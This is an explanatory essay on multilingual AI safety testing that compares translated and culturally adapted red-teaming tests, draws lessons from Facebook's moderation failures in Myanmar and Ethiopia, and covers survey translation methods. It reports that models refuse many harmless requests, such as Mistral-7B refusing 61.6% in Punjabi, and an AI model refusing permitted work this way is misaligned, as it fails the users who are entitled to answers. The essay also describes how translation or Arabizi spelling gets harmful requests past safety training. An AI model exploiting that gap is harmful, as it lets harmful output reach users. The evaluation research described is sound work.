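# Cultural knowledge and language fluency in multilingual AI safety research

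## What do fluency and cultural knowledge each contribute to AI safety work?

Multilingual AI safety research studies whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, behave safely in languages other than English. Most safety training and tests were first developed in English. To test a model in Thai, Amharic or Korean, researchers can either translate an English test or find out what causes harm where people speak the language and build a test from that.

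Translating a test requires language fluency, which here means the ability to correctly understand and produce the standard form of a language that schools teach. Building a test from local harms requires cultural knowledge, which means knowing a place's norms, taboos, institutions, laws, conflicts and threats well enough to judge what a text would do there. One person often has both. Whether AI safety needs researchers from non-English backgrounds for anything beyond translation depends on how often people have one without the other.

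### How developers make a model and test it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean text from across the internet. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns the patterns of language and a broad range of information. Post-training, where most safety training happens, then shapes the model's behaviour, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the outputs that people prefer. Finally, developers combine the model with other software, often including a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers, and release it.

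Mustafa and Wu (2026) point out in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* that models learn many languages in pre-training, but later safety training covers far fewer. A model can therefore become fluent in a language without being trained to refuse harmful requests in it.

Testing starts from a harm taxonomy, which lists and defines the kinds of output a model should not produce. Researchers then write requests that the model should refuse. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. Researchers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests to which the model gives a harmful answer, so 10 harmful answers to 200 requests is a rate of 5%.

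A model that refused every request would answer no harmful ones, but it would be useless. Careful testers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered at most 0.5% of the study's translated harmful requests but refused between 32% and 45% of harmless requests that used the same wording about a different object. Developers also report both measures. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model rarely over-refused but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

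Researchers can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so they hand much of the scoring to an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. A guard model is a separate model that classifies requests or answers as safe or harmful and can serve as the filter in a finished product. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) lists one guard model advertised as covering 17 languages and another as covering 119, with training data that relies heavily on machine translation from English, but notes that independent tests are less reassuring. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that specialised guard models did worse than general-purpose models on African languages, either missing harm or refusing too much.

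### What each task asks of a person

A multilingual safety project has five tasks: defining the harms, writing the test requests, translating them, judging the answers, and setting the threshold at which the model should refuse. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how public AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union did most of these tasks together in ten languages.

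The institutes applied the same five general categories of harm, such as privacy and violent crime, to every language. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) instead uses 25 subcategories for each country, derived from local institutions, platforms and laws. Drawing up such a list takes cultural knowledge but very little fluency in the test language, since a Korean lawyer, for example, could explain Korean fraud in English.

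Writing the requests requires knowing who would make them and why. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test that pairs text with images, separated this local knowledge from translation. Native speakers from each region checked every item in English for local accuracy before people translated the items into Hindi, Korean, Tamil and other languages.

Direct translation puts an English test item into another language while keeping its people, places and scenario. Cultural adaptation keeps the item's intent but makes its people, institutions and setting local. Direct translation needs fluency, and a machine can do much of it. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a home computer ran a machine-translated test in about two hours. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests, but gave 35 to the 375 versions in five other languages. The sample is small (zero out of 75 is compatible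 with a true rate of nearly 5%), and no native speaker checked the scoring, but the gap is large enough to justify a two-hour test. Vij and colleagues had native speakers validate 699 requests per language where full translations existed, and still concluded that literal translation was not enough. For instance, keeping English names in a translated request made it a mixture of languages.

Raters can judge some answers with fluency alone but need cultural knowledge for others. In Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and some other languages, the models opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway, which anyone who can read the whole answer will catch. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, refusals tended to avoid a flat no, which would be impolite, so a rater has to recognise the polite evasion as a refusal. The institutes found their LLM judge promising as a first pass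 but kept people to check it, especially on subtle harms. Annotators also sometimes changed their verdict when they saw the same item twice.

Because raters disagree, researchers report how much. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who label half the answers harmful at random will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

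Kappa equals 1 when raters agree on every item and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Raters who agree on 80% of items, where chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.6.

Setting the threshold for refusal is the least technical task, though it looks the most technical. *PowerBench* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones, so a stricter threshold usually means more harmless requests are refused, and this affects speakers of some languages more than others. In the South Asian test *IndicSafe* (2026), one older model, Mistral-7B, refused 61.6% of harmless requests in Punjabi. Whoever chooses how many harmless users to turn away in order to stop one harmful one needs to know how likely and how bad the harm is in that place, and needs some right to make the choice.

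### Five things inside "native speaker"

Projects tend to look for "native speakers" to do all this, and the phrase bundles five things together.

Fluency in the standard language is the most basic kind, and a good interpreter may have it without ever having lived in the country. Knowing dialect and slang is a separate skill. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which models stayed safe when requests were written in standard Arabic script but failed when the same language was written in Arabizi, the Latin-letter spelling that many Arabic speakers use online.

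Cultural knowledge also includes knowledge of norms and taboos. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can disparage a person of Asian descent as yellow outside and white inside. A slang dictionary can supply this meaning, but judging how much the word hurts, and between whom it passes as a joke, requires knowing the norms.

Knowledge of local institutions and threats includes knowing which militia is recruiting, which payment app fraudsters prefer, and what the law forbids people to say about the king. Many residents lack this knowledge. A retired teacher in Seoul may speak flawless Korean and observe every taboo but not know how the city's drug dealers advertise.

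The last item, the standing to speak for a community, is not a kind of knowledge. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) argues that communities should help specify the harms that affect them. On that view, an outsider who knew every relevant fact should still not decide alone.

Mustafa and Wu make a similar separation when they score published tests. They give each test separate marks from 0 to 2 for native-language data, dialect coverage, cultural adaptation, local harm categories and community validation, because a test can do well on one and badly on another. The marks are rough, as a second scorer who repeated part of the work agreed exactly with the first on 51% of marks and came within one point on 92%.

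### A constructed example

The following case is set in an imaginary country where most people are lowland farmers and upland families come down every year for the harvest.

An English test list includes a request for a social media post saying that Mexican immigrants spread disease and that Texans should drive them out. A translator puts the request word for word into the lowland language. The result is grammatical and measures whether refusals that the model learned in English carry over, but hardly anyone in the country would ever send it.

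Next, someone adapts it by replacing the Mexican immigrants with upland harvest workers and Texas with a lowland district. Fluency isn't enough to choose the right group, or to know that lowlanders accuse uplanders of stealing land rather than spreading disease, which means the accusation has to change too.

Suppose a user asks the model for a cheerful poster reminding neighbours to weed their gardens before the feast. Ten years earlier, a lowland radio station repeated "weed the gardens" in the weeks before mobs killed upland families. The poster is a threat if it appears near an election on a wall beside the workers' hostel. This is a local harm, recognisable only with knowledge of a particular society, and no English list of harms has an entry for gardening. A translator could translate the request perfectly without noticing the threat. An LLM judge without the history would mark the poster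 safe, and the attack success rate would stay at zero.

Blocking the phrase would not solve the problem, because most people who ask for a gardening poster mean it literally. Someone has to know when the phrase is dangerous. If lowlanders and uplanders disagree about that, someone also has to decide whose judgment to follow.

### How English-centred the research is

Yong and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the main conferences and workshops on computational linguistics. After discarding false hits, they counted 118 English-only papers for 2024 and 35 that covered any other language. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Languages with fewer resources mostly appeared in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, alongside roughly 30 other languages. About half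 of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, whereas every paper on other languages did.

The survey describes a widening gap between English-only papers and papers covering other languages. In absolute numbers, the gap did widen, from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, but the share of papers covering other languages changed much less. It was a little under a quarter in both 2023 (8 of 34) and 2024 (35 of 153). The search also required "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, so it would have missed a study of Nepali hate speech that used neither word.

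Similarly, Lucas and colleagues classed 189 of 207 studies as English-only or English-dominant. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) examined only work that covered languages other than English. That work included 111 languages, but fewer than 8% of the datasets included any language with almost no digital presence.

The fullest account of those thinly covered languages is *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026). They narrowed about 1,500 records to 50 studies, using a language model for part of the screening, and concluded that tests translated from English represent culturally rooted harms poorly. One study in the review found that a model responding in Hausa, a major West African language, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. The review included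 only studies published in English, which is a real limitation in this field.

### Two positions

One position is that local researchers supply knowledge that nobody else can. A translated test covers only the harms that its English authors thought of, so it cannot detect the gardening poster, however good the translation is. Lemofouet and colleagues report that local construction succeeded with LionGuard 2, a moderation tool for Singapore. Its developers used Singapore's own harm categories and text in Singlish, a local mix of English and other languages. The tool outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 tests, and adding naively translated training data made it worse.

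The opposing view is that these researchers mostly supply translation, which other people and machines can also provide. Simple translation is enough to expose large failures. Neuwinger and colleagues found that the open model Olmo-3.1-32B gave no harmful answers to 200 English requests but gave them to 13.7% of the translated versions. Translation also helps with detection. A study in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues found that translating text into English before classifying it beat multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that literal and localised requests in the same language have closely aligned internal representations, and that both connect only weakly to the model's English safety training. This suggests that the language itself accounts for much of the problem, although the evidence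 is correlational and the paper still recommends going beyond translated tests.

Neuwinger and colleagues automate cultural adaptation. Their system takes a harmful request in English, removes the words that make it harmful, translates the rest and fills in the gaps. For the local versions, it draws on a "cultural card", a machine-written list of a language's relevant groups, organisations, events and institutions. They made cards for the non-English languages in a set of 60, and the local versions exposed some failures that translation missed. Safety experts who spoke the languages rated the requests 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit.

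That is the strongest evidence so far that machines can do the adapter's job, but it is weaker than the number of languages suggests. The ratings cover 11 languages, with one or two raters each, and they score only what the system produced, so leaving a harm off the card doesn't lower its score. Every request is also derived from an English one. The system can replace Mexican immigrants with uplanders, but it has no way to arrive at the gardening poster, which contains no harmful words to remove. A defender of automation can reply that a resident only has to explain the phrase once for it to go on the card. The strength of that reply depends on how many harms are of this kind and how quickly new ones replace those already on the card.

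## What did Facebook's failures in Myanmar and Ethiopia show about local expertise?

Social media companies had to deal with local harms years before AI developers did. Facebook, whose parent company became Meta in October 2021, moderates posts with software that flags likely violations and reviewers who decide what to remove. In Myanmar and then in Ethiopia, posts that incited ethnic hatred stayed up, and critics often blamed a shortage of people who knew the languages and the countries. That shortage was real, but in both countries people with that knowledge also told the company what was happening, and it failed to act on much of what they said.

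### Myanmar

In 2017 an army crackdown drove some 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, from Myanmar into Bangladesh. Hateful posts about them had circulated on Facebook for years. The UN's Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar wrote in September 2018 that Facebook was the internet for most users in the country, and it judged the company's response to such posts slow and ineffective.

Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) reconstructed Facebook's staffing from employees' messages and the accounts of people who had reviewed posts. In 2014 Facebook had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015. At the outsourced office in Manila, English speakers handled posts from Myanmar, and one recalled reporting back that they didn't know the language. By June 2018 Reuters counted about 60 reviewers for the country, all working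 from abroad, and no Facebook employees in Myanmar. Meta never disclosed how many reviewers it had for the country during the 2017 atrocities, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). In Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn't easy*, a company spokesperson put the number at 99 in November 2018, or roughly one reviewer for every 180,000 users.

In the early years, Facebook did not have enough Burmese speakers to review posts in Myanmar. Reviewers needed to be able to read the posts before any knowledge of Buddhist nationalism could help them.

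The software had a different problem because people in Myanmar typed Burmese in two incompatible encodings, Zawgyi and Unicode. An encoding assigns a number to each character, and these two used many of the same numbers for different characters, so text typed in one could turn to nonsense when read in the other. A classifier that has learned to detect a slur in one encoding may miss it in the other. A company official acknowledged to Reuters that the way computers rendered Burmese fonts made slurs hard to detect. Ordinary phone users in Yangon could have described the problem, but fixing it required engineers.

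Machine translation failed too. Reuters found a Burmese post that urged people to kill every "kalar", a slur for Muslims. Facebook's translation feature turned it into an English sentence about not having a rainbow in Myanmar. Facebook later withdrew the feature. One bilingual tester could have caught this error in an afternoon. Translating text into English before classifying it carries the same risk, because the method works only as well as the translation.

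Facebook also made the opposite error with the same slur when, in 2017, it removed harmless posts along with others containing "kalar". Some of the harmless posts used ordinary Burmese words with the same syllables, such as the words for chickpeas and chair. That June, the company admitted that it had struggled to enforce its rule, which was meant to cover only attacks on people. Any fluent speaker can tell these ordinary words from the slur, but it takes cultural knowledge to judge whether "kalar" on its own is an insult or the older, neutral word for someone of Indian origin, and the answer can change as usage changes.

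Facebook had access to local experts who knew about these problems, but they were not on its payroll and lacked the power to change anything. Activists and researchers told Reuters that they had warned the company for years. Some of them belonged to a private Facebook group with company staff, including its policy chief for Asia and the Pacific, where they pointed out faults in the tool for reporting posts.

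One attempt to work with local groups went wrong for another reason. Amnesty International recounts that after riots in Mandalay in 2014, Facebook issued stickers for a local campaign against hate speech called Panzagar, or "flower speech". Users could post the stickers under hateful messages. The Diplomat's *Meta Should Pay Reparations to Rohingya Refugees, Rights Group Says* (2022) says the stickers may have made things worse, because the ranking software treated them as a sign of interest and promoted the posts. The campaigners knew the language and culture but had no way to know how the feed would count a sticker, and the people who did know apparently didn't consider it.

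In August 2018, a day after the Reuters investigation appeared, Facebook admitted it had been "too slow" and promised more Burmese speakers and better detection, according to NDTV's *Facebook says it was too slow to fight hate speech in Myanmar*. It had also commissioned the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) from the consultancy BSR. Facebook paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. According to Meta's summary in *Impact Assessment for Myanmar*, BSR found that before 2018 the company had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence.

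In its reply to BSR, Facebook (2018) said it had acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018 and had found 63% of them itself, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. The improvement is probably real, but the percentage is easy to misread because it covers only what Facebook removed. Suppose a country has a million hateful posts and Facebook removes 20,000, of which its software found 12,600 before any user reported them. Facebook can correctly report that it found 63% itself, even though 98% of the hateful posts are still online. According to an internal document from July 2019, quoted in The Diplomat, Facebook took action on about 2% of hate speech.

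### Ethiopia

Facebook already had the Myanmar assessment when war broke out in November 2020 between Ethiopia's federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF). Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, notes that nearly a year before the war, David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, had also called on social media companies to keep in regular contact with Ethiopian civil society and set up fast channels for reporting dangerous posts.

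Facebook's language coverage was better in Ethiopia than in Myanmar, though uneven. Meta told its Oversight Board that it employed reviewers for the country's four most widely spoken languages, Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. But its announcement of automatic hate speech detection named only Amharic and Oromo. If Tigrinya, the main language of the region at the centre of the war, had no classifier, its speakers would have depended more on someone reporting a post.

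Meta funds the Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. The Board's *Alleged crimes in Raya Kobo* (2021) follows one Amharic post through Meta's moderation system. In late July 2021, a man wrote that the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) had killed and raped civilians in the town of Raya Kobo, and that Tigrayan residents had helped. Meta's classifier scored the post too low for automatic removal, but Meta sent it to a human reviewer as part of a sample for improving the classifier. The reviewer, who was on the Amharic team, removed it as hate speech. The man appealed, and a second Amharic reviewer agreed with the first.

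Once the Board took up the case, Meta said the removal had been a mistake and restored the post. The Board ordered Meta to remove it again, but under a different rule from the one the reviewers had used. This rule bans unverifiable rumours that add to a risk of imminent violence. The poster wasn't in Raya Kobo, a communications blackout made his claim impossible to check, and readers were already writing comments about revenge. The Board also acknowledged a drawback of its ruling, since true reports of atrocities can save lives.

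On this post, the Amharic-language moderators reached the outcome that the Board later endorsed, but Meta overruled them despite having considerable expertise available. It had put Ethiopia in its highest risk category, a crisis team met weekly, and a regional team supplied context for the case. Meta told the Board that the crisis work had not affected its decision. It also could not consult the moderators' reasoning, because they recorded only which policy a post had broken and not why.

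Local staff can also get the language wrong. In the regional team's translation, Tigrayan teachers, health workers and merchants were leading the rebels to their victims, but in an outside translation company's version, these same people were the witnesses who had reported it. The Oversight Board found that both versions accused Tigrayan civilians of helping, so the difference didn't decide the case, though it would matter a great deal to a Tigrayan teacher. For its own review, the Board hired a language company for translation and a research institute with a network of more than 3,200 country experts for political and cultural context.

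In the Oversight Board's *Tigray Communication Affairs Bureau* decision (2022), two Amharic-speaking reviewers made the opposite mistake and left up a post telling government forces to surrender or die. Meta's temporary operations centre for Ethiopia passed the post to specialists, who removed it two days later. This is the best evidence from either country that expert staff with the authority to act make a difference. The first two reviewers may not have lacked cultural knowledge, though. The threat was explicit, so they presumably understood it but misjudged how the rules applied to armies at war. Such centres were also short-lived. Meta had opened two earlier ones for Ethiopia, in June and September 2021, and closed each within the month.

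If the family of Meareg Amare is right, Facebook didn't need a local expert to learn that posts about him were dangerous. In October 2021, Facebook posts identified Amare, a chemistry professor in the city of Bahir Dar, as Tigrayan and accused him of links with the TPLF. Commenters called him a snake. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. His son, Abrham Meareg, who knew the language and understood what the accusation could lead to, says that he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts and that it did nothing, according to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026).

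Other local people describe similar treatment. Meta ran a "trusted partner" programme that let chosen organisations flag dangerous content. Gathimba, who is openly critical of Meta, cites Ethiopian members who found the company complacent, including one who was told that Facebook staff were not "arbiters of truth". Gathimba also points to an internal document on "soft actions", which stop short of removing posts. On Gathimba's reading, the company preferred these because removals would hurt its measure of "meaningful social interaction", which tracked engagement. Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked thousands of pages of internal files in 2021, told the US Congress that Facebook was fuelling ethnic violence in Ethiopia. According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, she argued that the files revealed how little the company had done about it.

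The Oversight Board asked for an independent assessment of the platform's role in the war in Ethiopia, including whether its language capabilities were adequate. Meta answered in January 2022 that it had "invested significant resources in Ethiopia" to find and remove harmful content (Culliford, 2022). The Oversight Board's *Hotel in Ethiopia* (2024) records that Meta described the assessment as work it already did but published nothing to demonstrate it.

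No court has yet ruled on whether Facebook contributed to the killing. In December 2022 Abrham Meareg, the former Amnesty researcher Fisseha Tekle and a Kenyan group, the Katiba Institute, sued Meta in Kenya, where a contractor had been reviewing Facebook posts. They allege that the company's ranking software amplified incitement. Amnesty, an interested party in the case, called on Meta to compensate victims of the conflict in a report published in October 2023. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered there. The High Court rejected that argument in April 2025, and Meta's lawyers sought permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2025). The court then scheduled a hearing for 12 November 2026 on Meta's objections to new evidence.

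### Would more local experts have prevented the harm?

A company can lack expertise, or it can have expertise and ignore it. Hiring fixes only the lack.

Facebook's early record in Myanmar is the best argument for hiring more reviewers who read the local language. The company had one or two reviewers who could read Burmese for the whole country, so most hateful posts had no chance of a competent review. Amnesty International calls the understaffing a significant factor in the failure to remove them. More reviewers would very likely have removed more posts, but the staffing record can't show whether that would have stopped the army.

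However, the activists in the Myanmar chat group, the Ethiopian trusted partners and, by his own account, a son trying to protect his father all warned the company without success. A new employee with the same knowledge would have given Facebook roughly the same warning. If the company disregarded the warnings because acting on them was expensive or would have reduced engagement, it could have disregarded the employee too. It did overrule its own reviewers on Raya Kobo.

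Defenders of hiring can fairly reply that outside warnings are a poor substitute for staff. Local groups see only part of what people post, and no trusted partner flagged the Raya Kobo post. In a civil war, the people who report a post may also belong to one of the sides. The man who wrote about Raya Kobo suspected that TPLF supporters had reported him. A company that removed whatever its local contacts disliked would soon be favouring one faction, so it needs its own staff to distinguish real warnings from reports made for partisan advantage.

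Facebook's failures in Myanmar and Ethiopia are a good argument for employing local experts, but only where someone has to listen to them. The petitioners in Kenya seem to agree. According to Nothias, they ask for enough moderators with the right language skills and "socio-cultural understanding", and also ask Facebook to demote viral hateful content, which no moderator has the power to do.

### How much hate speech platforms remove

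If missing expertise were the main cause of moderation failures, platforms should do well in English, because they have always had enough people who understand English insults. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested this on Twitter, now X. From all public tweets posted in a 24-hour period in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought the company, they drew samples in eight languages, with separate English samples from four countries. Three native speakers labelled each of the 540,000 tweets according to Twitter's own policy. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

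About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The 20% that had disappeared is an overestimate of Twitter's enforcement, since it includes tweets that users deleted themselves. Account suspensions, which are certainly Twitter's doing, accounted for under 9%. Twitter was no more likely to remove violent hate than other hate. With other factors held constant, it was 29 percentage points more likely to remove a scam than a neutral tweet, and 17 points more likely to remove adult content, but for hate the difference was close to zero.

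Twitter removed the largest share of hateful tweets in English (26%) and the smallest in Portuguese (9%). These figures are based on 58 and 32 hateful tweets, and the variation between languages was not statistically significant. In this sample, Twitter left about three quarters of the hateful tweets online even in English, the language it knew best, so understanding what slurs mean evidently wasn't the obstacle there.

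Tonneau and colleagues then asked whether better enforcement was feasible. No classifier they tried was reliable enough to remove hateful tweets on its own. GPT-5.1, a language model that OpenAI released after the tweets were posted, caught much of the hate but also flagged a lot of harmless text. Classifiers were more useful for ranking tweets, with half of the hateful ones falling in the top 3.2% of scores. People could therefore review the highest-scoring tweets first, giving priority to those that were spreading.

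The study simulated this with three reviewers per tweet, each reading 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, which works out to about 267 decisions per moderator per day. The staffing that Twitter reported in 2023 would have prevented about a quarter of exposure to hate on average, but the effect varied by language. English, French and German speakers got a meaningful reduction, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese speakers got almost none. Preventing 80% of exposure would cost about 1.3% of annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages. The study concludes that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits.

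That conclusion is less secure for Burmese or Tigrinya. The study included only languages that already had a public hate speech dataset, and even among those, the best classifier for Turkish ranked hateful tweets far less accurately than the best one for French. The simulation also assumes that reviewers correctly handle every hateful tweet they see, but the study's own annotators agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.50 across all samples, and trained speakers made mistakes in both directions in the Ethiopian cases. A company therefore has to invest in local knowledge of languages like these before paying for review.

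### From moderating posts to testing models

A chatbot writes text when someone asks for it and doesn't decide who else will see it. Testing a chatbot therefore involves no direct counterpart to the central allegation in the Kenyan case, that Facebook's software pushed incitement into people's feeds, or to the problem with the flower stickers. A chatbot's developer may have commercial reasons to keep refusals low, but it doesn't gain engagement from angry comments on a post.

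Testers also have less context than moderators. The Oversight Board could see how many people had viewed the Raya Kobo post, what they had written underneath and what was happening in the war that week. Someone judging a model's answer usually sees only a request and a reply, and has to imagine where the text would end up. Cultural knowledge is arguably more important in testing than in moderation, because testers can't read the comments to find out how readers understand a phrase.

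Safety testing needs far fewer people than moderation. Moderation takes more people as users post more, which is why 99 reviewers were still few for 18 million users. A test item doesn't have to be rewritten for each user, and if developers correct the failure it exposes, the correction can reach everyone who uses the model in that language. A developer could learn a lot about Tigrinya from a dozen well-chosen people, so the cost of a large workforce is a weak excuse for having none. Mistakes can spread as widely as corrections, however. A model trained to refuse any request containing "kalar" would refuse chickpea recipes to users across the whole country.

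Refusing to write something also usually imposes less on a person than deleting what they have written. A model that declines to invent an atrocity story doesn't silence a witness. The difference is smaller when a user asks for help translating or tidying up their own testimony. The model then faces much the same problem as the Board, with an account that may or may not be true.

An attack success rate misleads in much the same way as Facebook's 63% figure. AI developers could also repeat the treatment of the Raya Kobo reviewers. If a developer hires Amharic speakers to rate answers but records only their verdicts and lets a central team reverse them, it pays for local expertise without using it. Recording the raters' reasons would take little effort, and anyone who wanted to overrule them would at least have to read why they had objected.

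## What have survey and test researchers learned about translating versus adapting?

Survey researchers ask people in many countries the same questions and compare the answers, which makes sense only if the questions mean the same thing everywhere. Psychologists who use an ability or personality test in a new country face the same problem. Both fields have developed ways to check whether a translation is correct and whether a correct translation still measures what the original did. Their methods apply to AI safety because a developer who reports attack success rates for Korean and Thai is also comparing answers across languages.

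### Back-translation

The psychologist Richard Brislin made back-translation a standard check. One translator puts the questionnaire into the new language, a second puts that version back into English, and someone compares the two English texts. If their meanings differ, the first translator corrects the translation. *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970) examines how the language, subject and difficulty of a text affected the result when 94 bilingual people at the University of Guam, who spoke ten languages between them, translated or back-translated six essays.

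Back-translation is attractive because the person in charge never has to read the new language, but that is also why it goes wrong. A translator who replaces each English word with its nearest dictionary equivalent may produce a stilted sentence that no native speaker would say. A back-translator who works the same way will recover the original almost word for word, so comparing the two English versions reveals no problem. A natural translation can come back looking quite different and be flagged as a possible error.

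Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give examples from German. Back-translation revealed an error when a question about campaigning by charities came back as one about election campaigning. It missed one in "I have felt downhearted and depressed", which came back as "I've felt low and depressed". The English looked fine, but the German had used "depressiv", which sounds more like a diagnosis than a mood. In a third case, "a club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation", which wrongly suggested a problem.

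These slips are part of a wider pattern. Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, examined records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey and had more people compare the original with the back-translation. These reviewers didn't consistently flag the same questions. Native speakers who checked the translations directly found many problems that back-translation had missed. cApStAn's *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys* attributes the method's popularity to the "illusory sense of control" it gives questionnaire authors. cApStAn is a translation firm with its own services to sell, but Behr's findings support its criticism.

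According to *Are We Asking the Same Questions in Different Contexts* (Mohamed, 2016), Brislin meant the method to be used with three other techniques: giving both versions to bilingual people, having a committee work on the translation, and trying it out on respondents.

### Team translation

In *Translation*, a chapter of the Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) no longer recommend back-translation. They recommend TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation), a team procedure that the survey researcher Janet Harkness developed for the European Social Survey.

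Two or more translators independently produce their own versions and note whatever gave them trouble. An experienced team that is short of money can instead divide the questionnaire, assigning questions to each translator in turn so that everyone gets some of every topic. The translators then review the versions question by question with a senior reviewer and people who know survey design. Reading the questions aloud helps to expose wording that people write but never say. An adjudicator makes the final decisions and signs off the result, taking advice if they don't know the language. The team tries the questionnaire on members of the public and revises it again. Throughout, it records the problems it met and what it decided, which Meta's moderators did not do with the Raya Kobo post.

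Some of the problems a team catches are purely linguistic. In one country, the nearest word for "employees" covered only office staff, so the translation had to say "employees and workers". Other errors come from misjudging the audience. One team translated "herbal remedies" as the technical term "phytotherapy". An independent assessor passed it as correct, but most respondents probably wouldn't have understood it.

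Researchers disagree somewhat about whether team translation costs more. Mohler and colleagues say it doesn't, because someone has to review a translation anyway. GESIS, a German social science institute, warns that TRAPD needs a bigger team and budget. GESIS is probably right that the translation itself costs more, but translation is a small part of a survey's cost.

Behr and Hanke designed an experiment to test whether a team procedure or back-translation gives better data. It started from German translations of International Social Survey Programme questions. The translations had 29 known problems, of which the team procedure removed all and back-translation left 22. A web survey in November 2020 then randomly showed respondents one version or the other of 15 questions. Answers to the two versions differed significantly on only five questions, and only one of those differences was clearly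 due to an error that back-translation had left in. A clumsy translation often does no measurable damage to the data, at least between languages as closely related as English and German.

### When a correct translation measures something else

Equal averages don't prove that people understood the question the same way, though. The web survey asked how far pollution and extreme weather had affected respondents' neighbourhood, and it also asked some of them what they had been thinking of when they answered. Among Germans who saw "Nachbarschaft", the dictionary translation of "neighbourhood", 8% had been thinking of their neighbours. None of those who saw "Wohngegend" (residential area) had, and only 1% of British respondents, who read the English, had. The average answers to the two German versions did not differ significantly.

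The survey also included a statement about limiting immigration to protect "our national way of life". Two German versions again gave similar averages, but people interpreted them differently. More people thought of fundamental values when the translation used "culture", while more ignored the follow-up question and just gave their opinion of immigration when it used "way of living". People who gave either kind of answer were more hostile to immigration than other respondents, so the two effects may have cancelled out. Two versions of a safety test could also give the same attack success rate by coincidence.

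In *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment*, van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997) summarize what can make scores from different cultures incomparable. Van de Vijver explains in *Towards a Theory of Bias and Equivalence* that the bias can be in the trait itself, in the whole test or in a single question.

Construct bias occurs when a trait means different things in two cultures. *Cross Cultural Research Methods in Psychology* (2015) uses the example of filial piety, the duty that children owe their parents. The Chinese idea is broader than the Western one and includes looking after parents who have grown old and needy. A Western questionnaire would leave out part of what Chinese respondents mean by filial piety, however good the translation. An English harm taxonomy with no entry for the gardening poster has the same defect.

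Method bias affects the whole test. For example, the samples may not be comparable, or people may answer an interviewer differently than they would answer a written form. In AI testing, an LLM judge that reads Amharic less well than English could distort every Amharic score.

Item bias affects a single question. cApStAn gives the example of translating "How many sides does a hexagon have?" into a language whose word for a hexagon means "six-sided figure". The translation is accurate, but it gives away the answer. A back-translator may well turn the phrase back into "hexagon", so comparing the back-translation with the original would not reveal the problem.

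Suppose that 200 pupils in each of two countries take a geometry test of 30 questions. In each country, 100 of them score low on the other 29 questions and 100 score high. Only country B's language has the word that gives away the answer. The (invented) results for the hexagon question are as follows:

| Score on the other 29 questions | Correct in country A | Correct in country B |
|---|---|---|
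| Low | 40 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| High | 90 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

The two countries are equally good at geometry, yet 65% of pupils in A and 96.5% in B get the question right. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. To detect it, they must compare pupils of equal skill, because a gap could otherwise reflect better geometry teaching in B. One such question raises B's average on the whole test by about a third of a point. Ten would raise it by about three points, enough to make B look better at geometry.

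### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance when people with the same level of the trait can be expected to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. A common way to check this is to model each answer as a straight line:

answer = starting point + slope × trait + error

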